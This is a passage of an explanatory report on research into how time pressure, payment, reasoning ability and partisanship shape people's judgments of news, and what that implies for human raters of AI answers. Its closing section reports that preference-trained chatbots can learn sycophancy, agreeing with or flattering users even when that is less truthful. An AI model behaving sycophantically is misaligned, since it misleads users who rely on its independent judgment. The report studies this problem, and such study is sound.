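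The average effect of deliberation depends on who is judging. About 15% of participants denied human-caused climate change. With that share, the first experiment's figures imply that deliberation lowered average agreement with the mistaken arguments by about 5 points. If each group's response stayed the same, deliberation would raise average agreement once deniers made up more than about 38% of the sample, or 46% with the second experiment's figures. Telling raters to take more time could therefore improve one pool's ratings and worsen another's.

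### What gets people to reflect

These experiments compare people who were rushed with people who worked at their own pace. A company that wants better AI ratings usually starts with raters who already work at their own pace and wants them to think harder. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, tested ways to prompt harder thinking in 3,667 British adults.

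Participants attempted five puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, but many people say 10. The control groups averaged 2.24 correct answers out of five. The table gives the effect of each method as Cohen's d, the difference from the control average in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

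| What participants did | Effect on correct answers (d) | Median time on the five puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzles | (control) | 93 seconds |
| Answered each within 5 seconds | −0.46 | 37 seconds |
| Answered each within 10 seconds | −0.38 | 44 seconds |
| Memorized a four-by-four dot grid before each | −0.23 | 79 seconds |
| Waited at least 10 seconds before each answer | −0.01 | 100 seconds |
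| Waited at least 20 seconds before each answer | 0.02 | 139 seconds |
| Read instructions to rely on reason | 0.01 | 105 seconds |
| Earned 20 pence per correct answer | 0.18 | 105 seconds |
| Explained each answer in writing | 0.19 | 389 seconds |
| Took a short training in common biases | 0.31 | 113 seconds |
| Took a longer version of the training | 0.58 | 127 seconds |

Participants did worse on the puzzles when rushed. Those who had to wait 20 seconds spent 50% more time on the puzzles than the control group but solved no more of them. The delays were short, and Isler and Yilmaz suggest that a longer wait might help when a question provokes strong emotion, because the emotion would have time to fade.

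Telling people to rely on reason also did not improve their scores, but it greatly increased how much they thought they had relied on reason (d = 0.93). A company that asked its raters whether they had thought carefully could easily conclude that the instruction had worked.

The longer training had the largest effect. Participants answered three questions designed to trigger common errors, such as ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. They then learned the right answers and why people miss them, wrote four sentences about the lesson, and saw a reminder to reconsider their first answer with every puzzle. However, both the training and the test consisted of reasoning problems, and recognizing a trick question is not much like recognizing a misleading summary of climate research, so the benefit may not carry over to political claims.

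Written explanations took about four times as long as the control condition and produced only a small gain, though they also reduced careless errors (wrong answers other than the tempting one). Isler and Yilmaz note that other experiments have found written justification useless or harmful. Little and Nunnari's second study suggests that having to argue for a score may also make raters more partisan on contested topics.

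Isler and Yilmaz also tested the two-answer procedure. Participants' second answers were better than their first, but no better than the control group's, so the gain came from removing the time pressure. Bago and Rand's result probably also shows only that people do better when they think normally than when they are rushed, not that thinking more than normal helps further.

Deadlines may also do more than make people rely on intuition. In Isler and Yilmaz's study, time pressure increased careless errors as well as tempting ones. The political experiments set their deadlines close to the average reading time, so some participants may not have finished reading. But confusion is unlikely to explain the deadlines' whole effect, because people who answer at random should show less partisan bias, and in the headline experiments the bias was just as large under time pressure.

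### Paying people to be right

People can have plenty of time to think and still not care whether they are right. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) changed how much people cared about being right in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Everyone judged 16 headlines, half of them true. Some participants could earn 50 cents for agreeing with nonpartisan fact-checkers on 13 headlines, or the maximum of one dollar for agreeing on 15.

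In the first experiment, payment raised the average number of correct answers from 10.4 to 11.0. Discernment rose from about 30 percentage points to 38, and the congruency effect fell from about 24 points to 16. Most of the change came from true headlines that favored the other party, of which unpaid participants accepted 38% and paid participants 52%. Payment had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines, either in this experiment or in the pooled data from all four.

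In Bago and Rand's main comparison, having more time led people to reject more false claims but did not change their partisan bias. Payment, by contrast, reduced the bias by getting people to accept true claims they would otherwise have dismissed. Paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, but that is unlikely to explain the drop in bias, since removing a strict deadline had not reduced it in the other experiments.

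Rathje and colleagues conclude that much of the partisan divide over news comes from a lack of motivation to be accurate. However, about 70% of the congruency effect remained when participants were paid for correct answers. Different prior beliefs could explain the rest, or a dollar may be too little to overcome people's loyalty to their side. Sultan's participants also earned money for correct answers, and they still favored headlines that suited their politics. Earlier studies of payment had mixed results, and in one, payment increased belief in false news.

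Paid participants may also have reported what they expected the fact-checkers to say. To address this, the fourth experiment included a prompt without payment. Participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing falsehoods damages a person's reputation. The researchers asked them to be as accurate as possible and promised feedback on their accuracy. Acceptance of true headlines favoring the other party rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% among paid participants. The prompt did not significantly improve overall discernment or reduce partisan bias, though the experiment was too small to detect small effects on either.

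The prompt doesn't fully settle the question, because someone who expects feedback also has a reason to guess the official answer. This may not matter much for rating AI answers, since a rater who privately disagrees with the experts but correctly reports what they would say still produces an accurate label.

The second experiment shows that a competing goal can reduce the benefit of paying people for accuracy. Some participants were paid both for judging accuracy correctly and for first identifying headlines that members of their own party would like. Their discernment score was 2.4 out of 8, compared with 3.0 for people paid only for accuracy and 2.0 for people who weren't paid. The party task therefore cancelled more than half of the gain. Raters don't usually have to predict what their party would like, but many have to judge how appealing an answer is as well as whether it is true. These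 experiments didn't test whether judging appeal interferes with judging truth in the same way.

### From a headline to an AI answer

The people in these experiments resembled AI raters in some ways, as they were online workers judging material in private for small payments. The material was much less similar to what AI raters judge.

One of the false headlines in Rathje's experiments claimed that the White House chef had quit because Donald Trump had eaten nothing but fast food for six months. Democrats might like the story more than Republicans, but people in both parties know enough about presidents and chefs to find it unlikely, and a moment's thought should make both more doubtful. This may be why deliberation reduced belief in false headlines on both sides. It would have improved accuracy by getting people to use what they knew, which was mostly right on such claims.

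The invented answer B, which plays down the difference between cloth and surgical masks, contains nothing so strange. A rater who thinks about it for longer has only her own beliefs about masks to check it against. If those beliefs are wrong, she may end up more confident in the false answer, as climate deniers did with the arguments against human-caused warming. The climate experiments are therefore a better guide to AI ratings than the headline experiments, at least when the answer is well argued and the rater can't look anything up.

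An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026) notes that even factual news reports from mainstream outlets can support a misleading narrative. To catch this, a rater would have to notice what the answer left out, a skill that headline experiments with a yes-or-no question about accuracy don't measure.

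Extra time could help people rating AI answers more than it helped people judging headlines, because the answers are longer. A person can read a headline in seven seconds, but a rater may have several long answers to read before ranking them. A hurried rater may skim the later ones or miss a qualification, and more time would let her finish reading. The benefit should stop once she has read everything properly. The delays Isler and Yilmaz tested give little reason to expect much from more time after that, unless the rater has been trained to use it or has new information to consider.

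Raters also compare answers, which none of these participants did. In the climate experiments, nobody saw both versions of the same argument. A rater who reads that cloth masks let more aerosol through and then reads that the difference is negligible at least learns that the point is disputed. This might prompt her to examine both claims, or just make it easier to pick the one she already believed.

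Paying for accuracy is the only method here that reduced partisan bias, but it requires questions with known answers. A company could mix such questions into the rating tasks and pay raters a bonus for getting them right. It could not do this for value questions, such as whether schools should require masks. Isler and Yilmaz see the same obstacle for political and religious judgments.

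## Whether better reasoners are more biased

A company that can't get its raters to think harder could instead hire better reasoners, for example by giving applicants a reasoning test. On the classical account, this should make ratings more accurate on every topic. On the motivated account, it should make them less accurate on contested topics, because the best reasoners are also the best at defending what their side believes.

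### Kahan's case

Kahan notes in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* that in opinion surveys, Americans who score highest on tests of reflective reasoning are the most divided over climate change and gun control. If political bias came from careless thinking, they should be the least divided.

He explains this by incentives. One person's opinion on climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she can lose the trust of friends and colleagues who disagree with it. She therefore has good reason to read the evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with them, and a skilled reasoner can do this even with evidence that others can't follow. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) add in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that very few facts become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't split into opposing groups over whether antibiotics treat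 bacterial infections, for example, and better reasoners should do better on questions like that.

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, tested the idea on 1,750 American adults. They took a three-question Cognitive Reflection Test and then rated on a six-point scale whether the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Kahan told one group only that psychologists believed it was good evidence. He told a second group that people who accept climate change had scored higher than people who reject it, and told a third group the opposite.

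In the first group, left-leaning and right-leaning participants both rated the test 3.0. When Kahan said that people who accept climate change did better on it, the left rated it 3.5 and the right 2.4. When he said that skeptics did better, the left rated it 2.6 and the right 3.1.

People who had done well on the test were more divided along political lines, but the difference was clear in only one group. Among participants who heard that skeptics score higher, those with no correct answers hardly split along political lines, and the split was 28 percentage points wider (plus or minus 19) among those with two correct answers. Among participants who heard the opposite, the split was 8 points wider (plus or minus 11) among those with two correct answers, which could easily be chance.

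Kahan's question also has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the better reasoners judged worse. Someone who is sure the climate is warming has some reason to distrust a test of open-mindedness on which skeptics score highly, whatever group she belongs to.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The questions in the motivated numeracy experiment do have correct answers. Kahan and colleagues used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, in 1,111 American adults. They then showed each participant the results of an invented study and asked what the results meant.

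Some participants read about patients with a skin rash, some of whom had used a new cream. Others read about cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* reports that the counts were the same in both cases.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Share in column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream, or cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
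| Patients who did not, or cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Suppose column 1 counts patients whose rash got better. Most people who used the cream improved, and they outnumber the untreated people who improved by 223 to 107. Both comparisons suggest that the cream works. But many more patients used the cream than went without it, so the proportions matter more than the counts. Of those who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so people who used it were more likely to get worse. If the researchers swap the column headings, the right answer reverses, and the quick reading is still wrong.

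The gun versions give partisans a reason to think further only when they dislike the quick answer. If column 1 counts cities where crime rose, the quick answer is that the ban increased crime. A conservative who expected this can stop there. A liberal who dislikes the answer may look again, and if she is good with numbers, she will see that crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban. Swapping the headings reverses their positions, so it is the conservative who has a reason to look again.

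The results fit this story. Kahan and colleagues compared partisans who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with partisans who had answered three.

| Who was reading, and what the gun data showed | Extra chance of a correct answer with high numeracy |
|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans, ban linked to more crime (congenial) | 21 points (±16) |
| Conservative Republicans, ban linked to less crime (uncongenial) | 3 points (±16) |
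| Liberal Democrats, ban linked to less crime (congenial) | 32 points (±20) |
| Liberal Democrats, ban linked to more crime (uncongenial) | 11 points (±20) |

Less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. Among highly numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points. When the table was about a skin cream, politics made no meaningful difference at either level of numeracy.

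These averages are imprecise, which weakens the evidence. The gap grew by 20 points, plus or minus 16, so the true growth could be as little as 4 points. The margins of error on the uncongenial rows are also wide enough that numeracy could have helped there.

Taken at face value, the experiment shows that numerate people judged political data better than others did when the correct answer suited their politics, and about as well, or slightly better, when it didn't. A company that picked numerate raters on this evidence would get more correct judgments but also a larger partisan gap.

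One unplanned result suggests that beliefs as well as political loyalties affected people's answers. A participant of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when the data linked the ban to more crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban not to work. If so, even expectations shared across parties changed how people read the table.

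### Attempts to repeat the result

Most later studies have not found that numeracy increases partisanship. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts six independent teams that did not reproduce the result, three that got mixed results, and one, in Australia, that reproduced it. One of the mixed results is from *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021).

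The number of failed replications depends on what a replication has to show. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration policy. They write that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, because people read the data in line with their outlook, but they found no sign that highly numerate people did so more. Stagnaro and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure, since the increase with numeracy is what distinguishes Kahan's theory. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project website disputed another of the six failures, an experiment that Ballarini and Sloman had run mainly to test a way of reducing bias.

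*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) gave 1,114 participants similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some people promoted as a treatment. Democrats and Republicans gave correct answers at nearly the same rates in every version, so there was no partisan gap for numeracy to widen. People may still be biased when they rate chatbot answers about masks, because they often have to take those answers on trust, whereas a table gives them the evidence.

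The original researchers suggested that some replications had failed because their samples were small and didn't represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of those researchers had accepted as representative enough. Each participant read about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, and the tables used the original study's numbers.

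Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants did better, by about the same amount whether the answer suited them (a coefficient of 0.111) or not (0.110). On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the results leaned in the opposite direction from his. The partisan gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among people above it, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only the taxation results resembled Kahan's, and they weren't significant either.

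The replication is better evidence than the original because its sample was twice as large and its topics were more varied. People's reactions to these issues may have changed between the original study in 2013 and the replication in 2022, but Kahan's theory doesn't predict that the effect would have disappeared.

Stagnaro and colleagues also tested a proposal by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), that skilled reasoners rely more on their prior beliefs, not on group loyalty. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched what they already believed, but numeracy did not strengthen this tendency. Accounting for prior beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1, and the remaining partisan bias was about equal in skilled and unskilled reasoners.

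### Reflective readers of headlines

*Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019), whose data Batailler and colleagues later reanalyzed, tested how well people judge political news, a broader skill than reading a table. People with higher Cognitive Reflection Test scores believed fewer false headlines, whichever side the headlines favored. If they had used their reasoning to protect their own side, they should have believed more of the false headlines that favored it.

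But fabricated headlines may be too absurd for even a skilled partisan to defend, so Ross and colleagues added hyperpartisan headlines, which describe real events in a slanted way. In one, prosecutors took the "stupid things" Donald Trump had said on Fox and used them against him in court within two hours. Trump had said something on television that was relevant to a court case, but the headline left out what he said and added an insult. A chatbot answer that gets its facts right and still misleads is more like a slanted headline than a fabricated one.

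Ross and colleagues recruited 1,973 Americans, about half through Mechanical Turk and half through Lucid, a service that matches its samples to the national population. Each person saw 30 headlines with the sources removed. Half the participants said whether each headline described a real event in an accurate and unbiased way, and the other half said whether they would share it.

The table shows how reflection scores in the Mechanical Turk sample correlated with judging a headline accurate. A negative number means more reflective people judged fewer headlines of that kind accurate.

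| | False | Hyperpartisan | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, congenial headlines | −0.36 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| Democrats, uncongenial headlines | −0.32 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| Republicans, congenial headlines | −0.35 | −0.21 | 0.22 |
| Republicans, uncongenial headlines | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.21 |

The motivated account, as Ross and colleagues state it, predicts positive correlations for congenial headlines that are false or slanted, but there are none here or in the Lucid sample. Reflective people were generally better at telling true headlines from false or slanted ones, although the link was weaker in the Lucid sample, where participants scored much lower on the reflection test and varied less.

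The table also shows signs of selective reasoning. More reflective Democrats were harder on slanted headlines that favored Republicans, but hardly any harder on those that favored Democrats. More reflective Republicans accepted more true headlines that favored their side and fewer that favored the other. In all four groups (two parties in two samples), the average correlation was lower for uncongenial headlines than for congenial ones, as we would expect if the congruency effect grew with reflection. Correlations are a rough guide to this, and several of the differences are small.

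Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the Republican results are compatible with the motivated account. They suggest that the choice of headlines could be responsible, that the Republican group mixed social conservatives with libertarians, who tend to do well on reflection tests, or that conservatives engage in more motivated reasoning. Other experiments give little support to the last explanation. Kahan found about as much bias on the left as on the right. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston also found little evidence of a difference, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who rechecked it.

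The sharing results show that people can believe a claim without being willing to endorse it. In both samples, more reflective Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to judge true pro-Republican headlines accurate, but less willing to share them (correlations of −0.25 and −0.30). Among Democrats, reflection was unrelated to willingness to share true pro-Democratic headlines. People choose what to share for many reasons, so these results don't directly test bias. But ranking one AI answer above another is also a kind of endorsement, and a rater could recognize an unwelcome answer as true and still rank it low.

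### More accurate and more partisan

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled raw data from 31 American studies in which people judged headlines one at a time. This gave them 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people, enough to detect effects that single studies would miss. They used signal detection theory to measure discrimination (sensitivity) and thresholds separately.

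People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of analytic thinking, were much better at telling true headlines from false ones. Average discrimination was 1.19 on a scale like d′, and it was 0.66 higher for someone one standard deviation above the average in analytic thinking than for someone one standard deviation below. High scorers were also more inclined to call headlines false.

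People accepted congenial headlines more readily than uncongenial ones, an effect of 0.29. The effect was stronger among high scorers, at about 0.37 for the high scorer in the comparison above and 0.21 for the low scorer. The difference between the two (the interaction) was 0.16, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.24.

The next table converts these estimates into approximate percentages for a typical participant, comparing headlines one standard deviation above and below average in congeniality. The calculation leaves out effects that Sultan and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

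| | Low scorer | High scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial true headlines accepted | 73% | 79% |
| Congenial false headlines accepted | 40% | 24% |
| Uncongenial true headlines accepted | 65% | 67% |
| Uncongenial false headlines accepted | 32% | 14% |
| Discernment | 33 points | 54 points |
| Congruency effect | 8 points | 11 points |

Discernment and the congruency effect both rise, so each account is partly right, but the two increases are very different in size. The high scorer does better on all four kinds of headline, including the false ones that favor her side, where the motivated account predicts she will do worst. She is more partisan only in that her judgment improves unevenly. She rejects more false claims from both sides but is somewhat more lenient toward her own side's claims.

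The bias found in the meta-analysis is a difference in thresholds. When Sultan and colleagues used Pennycook and Rand's definition, which compares discernment on congenial and uncongenial claims, they found no reliable bias and no sign that analytic thinking created one.

Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the link between analytic thinking and partisanship because it is small. Eight of the 31 studies had no measure of analytic thinking, and the researchers gave everyone in those studies the average score, so those studies provide no evidence about the link. Sixteen had no record of which party each headline favored, so the researchers used GPT-4 to supply the missing labels. On headlines the researchers had already classified, GPT-4's labels matched theirs 88% of the time.

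Familiarity could also explain part of the result. People see more news that favors their own side, and they tend to believe headlines they have seen before. Only six studies measured familiarity, so Sultan and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. If analytic people also follow the news more closely, their apparently greater loyalty might come partly from having seen more of their side's stories.

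The meta-analysis is harder to reconcile with Stagnaro's null result. Sultan and colleagues note that a small effect would explain why small studies missed it, but not why large ones did. They suspect part of the reason is that researchers have measured "cognitive ability" as numeracy, reflection, education or intelligence and treated the results as comparable.

The tasks also differ, which may matter more. The table contains everything needed to read it correctly, while a headline contains almost no evidence, so readers have to rely on their prior beliefs, which differ between the parties. If analytic readers apply those beliefs more consistently, they would be more partisan about headlines but not about tables. The meta-analysis did not measure prior beliefs, so this explanation is untested.

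### Why a high score is not the same as more time

A high reflection score doesn't necessarily mean that a person took longer to think. The high scorer in the table has 21 points more discernment than the low scorer, but we can't conclude that slowing down would help the low scorer close any of that gap.

High and low scorers differ in many other ways. In Kahan's sample, people with more education and income scored higher, and they may simply know more about politics. Sultan and colleagues say it is unclear what the test measures. High scorers might put in more effort, override their biases, use better rules of thumb or recall more useful facts, such as which outlets are credible, and only some of these take extra time.

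More analytic people had a larger congruency effect, but this doesn't mean that thinking made them more partisan. People who care a lot about politics might both enjoy reasoning about it and have strong loyalties. When Bago and Rand had the same people judge headlines quickly and then again with more time, discernment improved and the congruency effect hardly changed.

### What the scores mean for hiring raters

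A company can choose high scorers as raters without knowing why they do better, as long as they do. If the main results carry over to AI answers, a company that hired people who scored one standard deviation above average would get noticeably more accurate judgments on contested facts, including claims that favor the raters' own side.

How much this bias affects the average rating depends on the mix of raters. If half come from each side, their preferences roughly cancel when the company averages several ratings per answer, but not when it relies on a single rater for each. In a pool with 70% from one side, the average rating favors that side's claims by 40% of the congruency effect. This would be about 3 points with low scorers and 4 points with high scorers, so balancing the pool would reduce the slant much more than choosing less analytic raters.

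Checking applicants' education or asking whether they enjoy thinking is easier than testing them, but a poor substitute. Sultan and colleagues found that people with more formal education were no better at telling true headlines from false ones and were slightly more inclined to believe headlines of either kind. Psychologists call enjoyment of thinking "need for cognition". *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* cites research that found weak or inconsistent links between this trait and belief in misinformation after accounting for general ability. Where a company recruits may matter nearly as much as how it tests. Mechanical Turk participants outperformed Lucid participants by 0.60 on the discrimination scale, although Sultan and colleagues can't say whether this reflects ability, experience with such tasks or attention.

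If a company tested applicants directly on political headlines, it would tend to select Democrats, who were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones in the meta-analysis, by 0.42. Sultan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because misinformation more often favors Republican positions and true news more often favors Democratic ones. The Cognitive Reflection Test has less of this problem. Kahan found that scores were nearly unrelated to political ideology, although Republicans scored slightly higher than Democrats.

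The reflection test would still change the pool of raters in other ways. In Kahan's sample, about 60% of people got none of the three questions right and only about 20% got two or more, so even a modest cutoff would exclude most applicants. Men and white participants scored higher, and more religious people scored lower, even after Kahan accounted for education and income. On a factual question about masks, this might be acceptable in exchange for more accurate ratings. On questions of value, such as whether a doctor may help a patient to die, the test would not make ratings more accurate, and it would leave religious people underrepresented among those deciding which answers the model should give.

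Applicants could also learn the answers, since puzzles like the bat and the ball are easy to find online. Kahan warned that many Mechanical Turk workers had already seen them, which might make their scores unreliable. Ross and colleagues cite later evidence that the test still predicts what it is supposed to after people have taken it several times. But that evidence comes from research participants, who had little to gain from a high score, whereas applicants for paid work have a reason to look up the answers.

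## How raters' own views affect their ratings of AI answers

Good reasoners have political views too, so a company needs to know how strongly those views affect ratings of AI answers. Ratings of headlines are only a limited guide, because a chatbot's answer often gives advice or argues for a policy. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ratings of chatbot answers with 7,434 American participants, in a dataset they call PARETO.

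### Approval of answers about political values

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they picked a standard survey question that splits people into two sides, such as whether abortion should be legal. They took ten user questions per issue from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly slanted toward either side. Five chatbots answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question, one arguing for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs.

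Each participant got four of the issues at random. For each issue, participants stated their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response," on a five-point scale. The study's 208,152 ratings therefore come from 29,736 readings of an answer. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so each step is worth 0.25.

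| Answer | Average approval, more conservative side | Average approval, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT giving both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama's usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
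| Grok's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Participants' approval averaged about 0.75 ("agree") for answers that took their side and just under the midpoint for answers that took the other side. The difference, called the congruency effect, was about 0.27, or slightly more than one step on the five-point scale.

Balanced answers scored only 0.06 (about 8%) lower than answers that took the participant's side, and people on both sides of the issue approved of them almost equally. They scored well above the midpoint between the two one-sided kinds, about 0.61, where they would have scored if people liked an answer in proportion to how much of it they agreed with. People seem to dislike hearing only the other side's case far more than they like hearing only their own.

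Even a small preference could matter in a ranking, which shows the order of the answers but not the distance between them. The conservative side rated the answer written for it highest on 85% of the issues, and the liberal side did so on 70%. Each side rated the balanced answer highest on only 5%. Since each person rated one answer per issue, we don't know how the same people would have ranked several answers side by side. But if they ranked them as they rated them, answers written for one side would usually beat balanced ones among raters on that side.

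Some groups also reacted more strongly than the averages show. When answers included the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of any mention of the opposing case. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that the issue does not have two sides.

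Asking raters whether an answer is fair, instead of whether they approve of it, would probably do little to reduce the influence of their own views. Participants agreed with the statement "This AI response is fair" about as much for balanced answers as for answers that argued only their side. Their responses to all the statements were also strongly correlated, as if they formed one overall impression and used it to answer every question.

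Recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not be enough either, because a pool of raters split evenly by party could still lean heavily one way on an issue like the death penalty. Many participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others, and their views on labor unions and the death penalty had little relation to their views on most other issues.

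### What approval can't show about facts

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether people favored carbon taxes, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Approval on such questions can be even-handed, though it can't be right or wrong. The fairness ratings suggest that many participants were not even-handed, since they objected little to one-sided answers that favored their own side.

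The answers also contained factual claims, but the researchers didn't measure whether raters could tell true claims from false ones. PARETO therefore doesn't show whether raters would have preferred a false answer that suited their politics to a true one that didn't.

Stray and colleagues suggest that requiring approval from both sides would encourage factual accuracy, because each side has a reason to catch the other's errors. They have not tested this. A model trained that way might instead learn to leave out true facts that annoy either side.

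PARETO doesn't separate group loyalty from prior beliefs either, and the researchers did not vary how long people thought. The effect appeared even though participants had to write at least 60 characters of feedback on each answer.

### Credibility labels and factual claims

Politics had a much smaller effect when people judged whether news was accurate. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw labels from the news service GroundNews showing political leaning, and a third saw the same kind of label with the leaning reversed. A fourth group saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether each headline was accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate.

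People gave more credit to headlines with GroundNews labels when the headlines matched their politics, and discounted them when they didn't. Reversing the labels weakened or reversed this preference, which suggests that readers were reacting partly to the label's political identity. ChatGPT's labels raised accuracy ratings by similar amounts, on average, whether or not the headline matched the reader's politics.

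Readers responded somewhat differently to ChatGPT's verdicts depending on their politics, but they also accepted verdicts against their own side. When ChatGPT labeled a headline from their side inaccurate, their ratings of it fell sharply. Based on the reported test statistics, the label accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, while the interaction between label and political match accounted for about 1%. The one-third figure probably overstates ChatGPT's influence, because each headline apparently carried the same label for everyone, and headlines labeled accurate may have looked more believable to begin with.

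Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, analyzed data from 522 people who appear to come from the same experiment. Participants rated the accuracy of headlines from their own side 0.5 points higher than that of headlines from the other side, on a scale from 0 to 10. That is about 5% of the scale, compared with 27% for the one-sided answers in PARETO. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the headlines reported news while the PARETO answers argued for a policy, and PARETO participants rated approval instead of accuracy. Even so, the figures suggest that a company would see less political bias if it asked raters whether an answer is accurate than whether they like it.

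Readers who accept ChatGPT's verdict regardless of their politics will be less partisan, but only as accurate as ChatGPT. They may also stop trusting it if they come to think it has taken a side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among economists on an economic question. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the consensus view in a three-round conversation. Some participants first read a warning that its training data favored sources from the opposing party. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased. If the same holds for raters, one who thinks a chatbot leans against her party might distrust even its correct answers on economics.

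### When the text settles the answer

Raters also answer narrower questions, such as whether an answer expresses an opinion. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, studied a similar task with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read sentences about what a political party had said and marked the party as in favor, against or taking no stance. They were not asked to judge whether the party's claims were true.

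Some sentences stated a position, such as Republicans saying that immigration should be made more difficult. Others were vague, such as Republicans saying that many immigrants were crossing the border. The researchers replaced the party's name with an X for some participants to see whether hiding it would reduce bias.

The researchers expected people to label a party's position less accurately the further their own views were from the party's. Across the whole experiment, this distance had practically no effect in either country. Most people labeled the clear sentences correctly.

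People disagreed more about the vague sentences, but their disagreement did not follow a simple partisan pattern. Under a strict rule, which made "no stance" the correct label for these sentences, Dutch participants furthest from the party were right about 40% of the time and those closest to it about 30%. Under a looser rule that let people infer a position, Americans further from the party did slightly worse, by about 5 percentage points. About 85% of people read a position into the vague sentences when the party's name was visible and 80% did when it was hidden, but hiding the name did not reduce the influence of ideology.

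Van der Velden and colleagues also warn against treating every disagreement as an error. Participants who knew more about politics were more likely to infer a position from a vague sentence. Doing so was an error under the strict rule, but these participants may well have understood what the party meant.

The result is encouraging for questions that a rater can answer from the text alone. A rater who opposes mask mandates should be able to say whether an answer recommends one. If the company asks whether the answer is "balanced" or "misleading," she has much more room for interpretation, because she has to compare it with what she thinks a good answer would include.

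None of these experiments tested whether raters accept false AI answers that suit their politics. The debate experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closer, since it compared judges who held mainstream views on COVID-19 with judges who held skeptical ones.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

If raters dislike answers that oppose their views, training on their ratings could teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or flatters them even though independent judgment would serve them better.

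In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined whhuman preference data favors answers that agree with the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that it can, even when those answers are no more truthful. The chatbots of 2023 are now several generations old, but companies still train models on people's preferences.

The finding differs slightly from a congruency effect because the user who asked the question and the rater who compares the answers may have different politics. A rater might favor an answer that agrees with the user because she agrees too, or because she thinks a polite assistant should not contradict people. A pool of raters with varied views would reduce the problem in the first case but not in the second, where raters on both sides would reward flattery.

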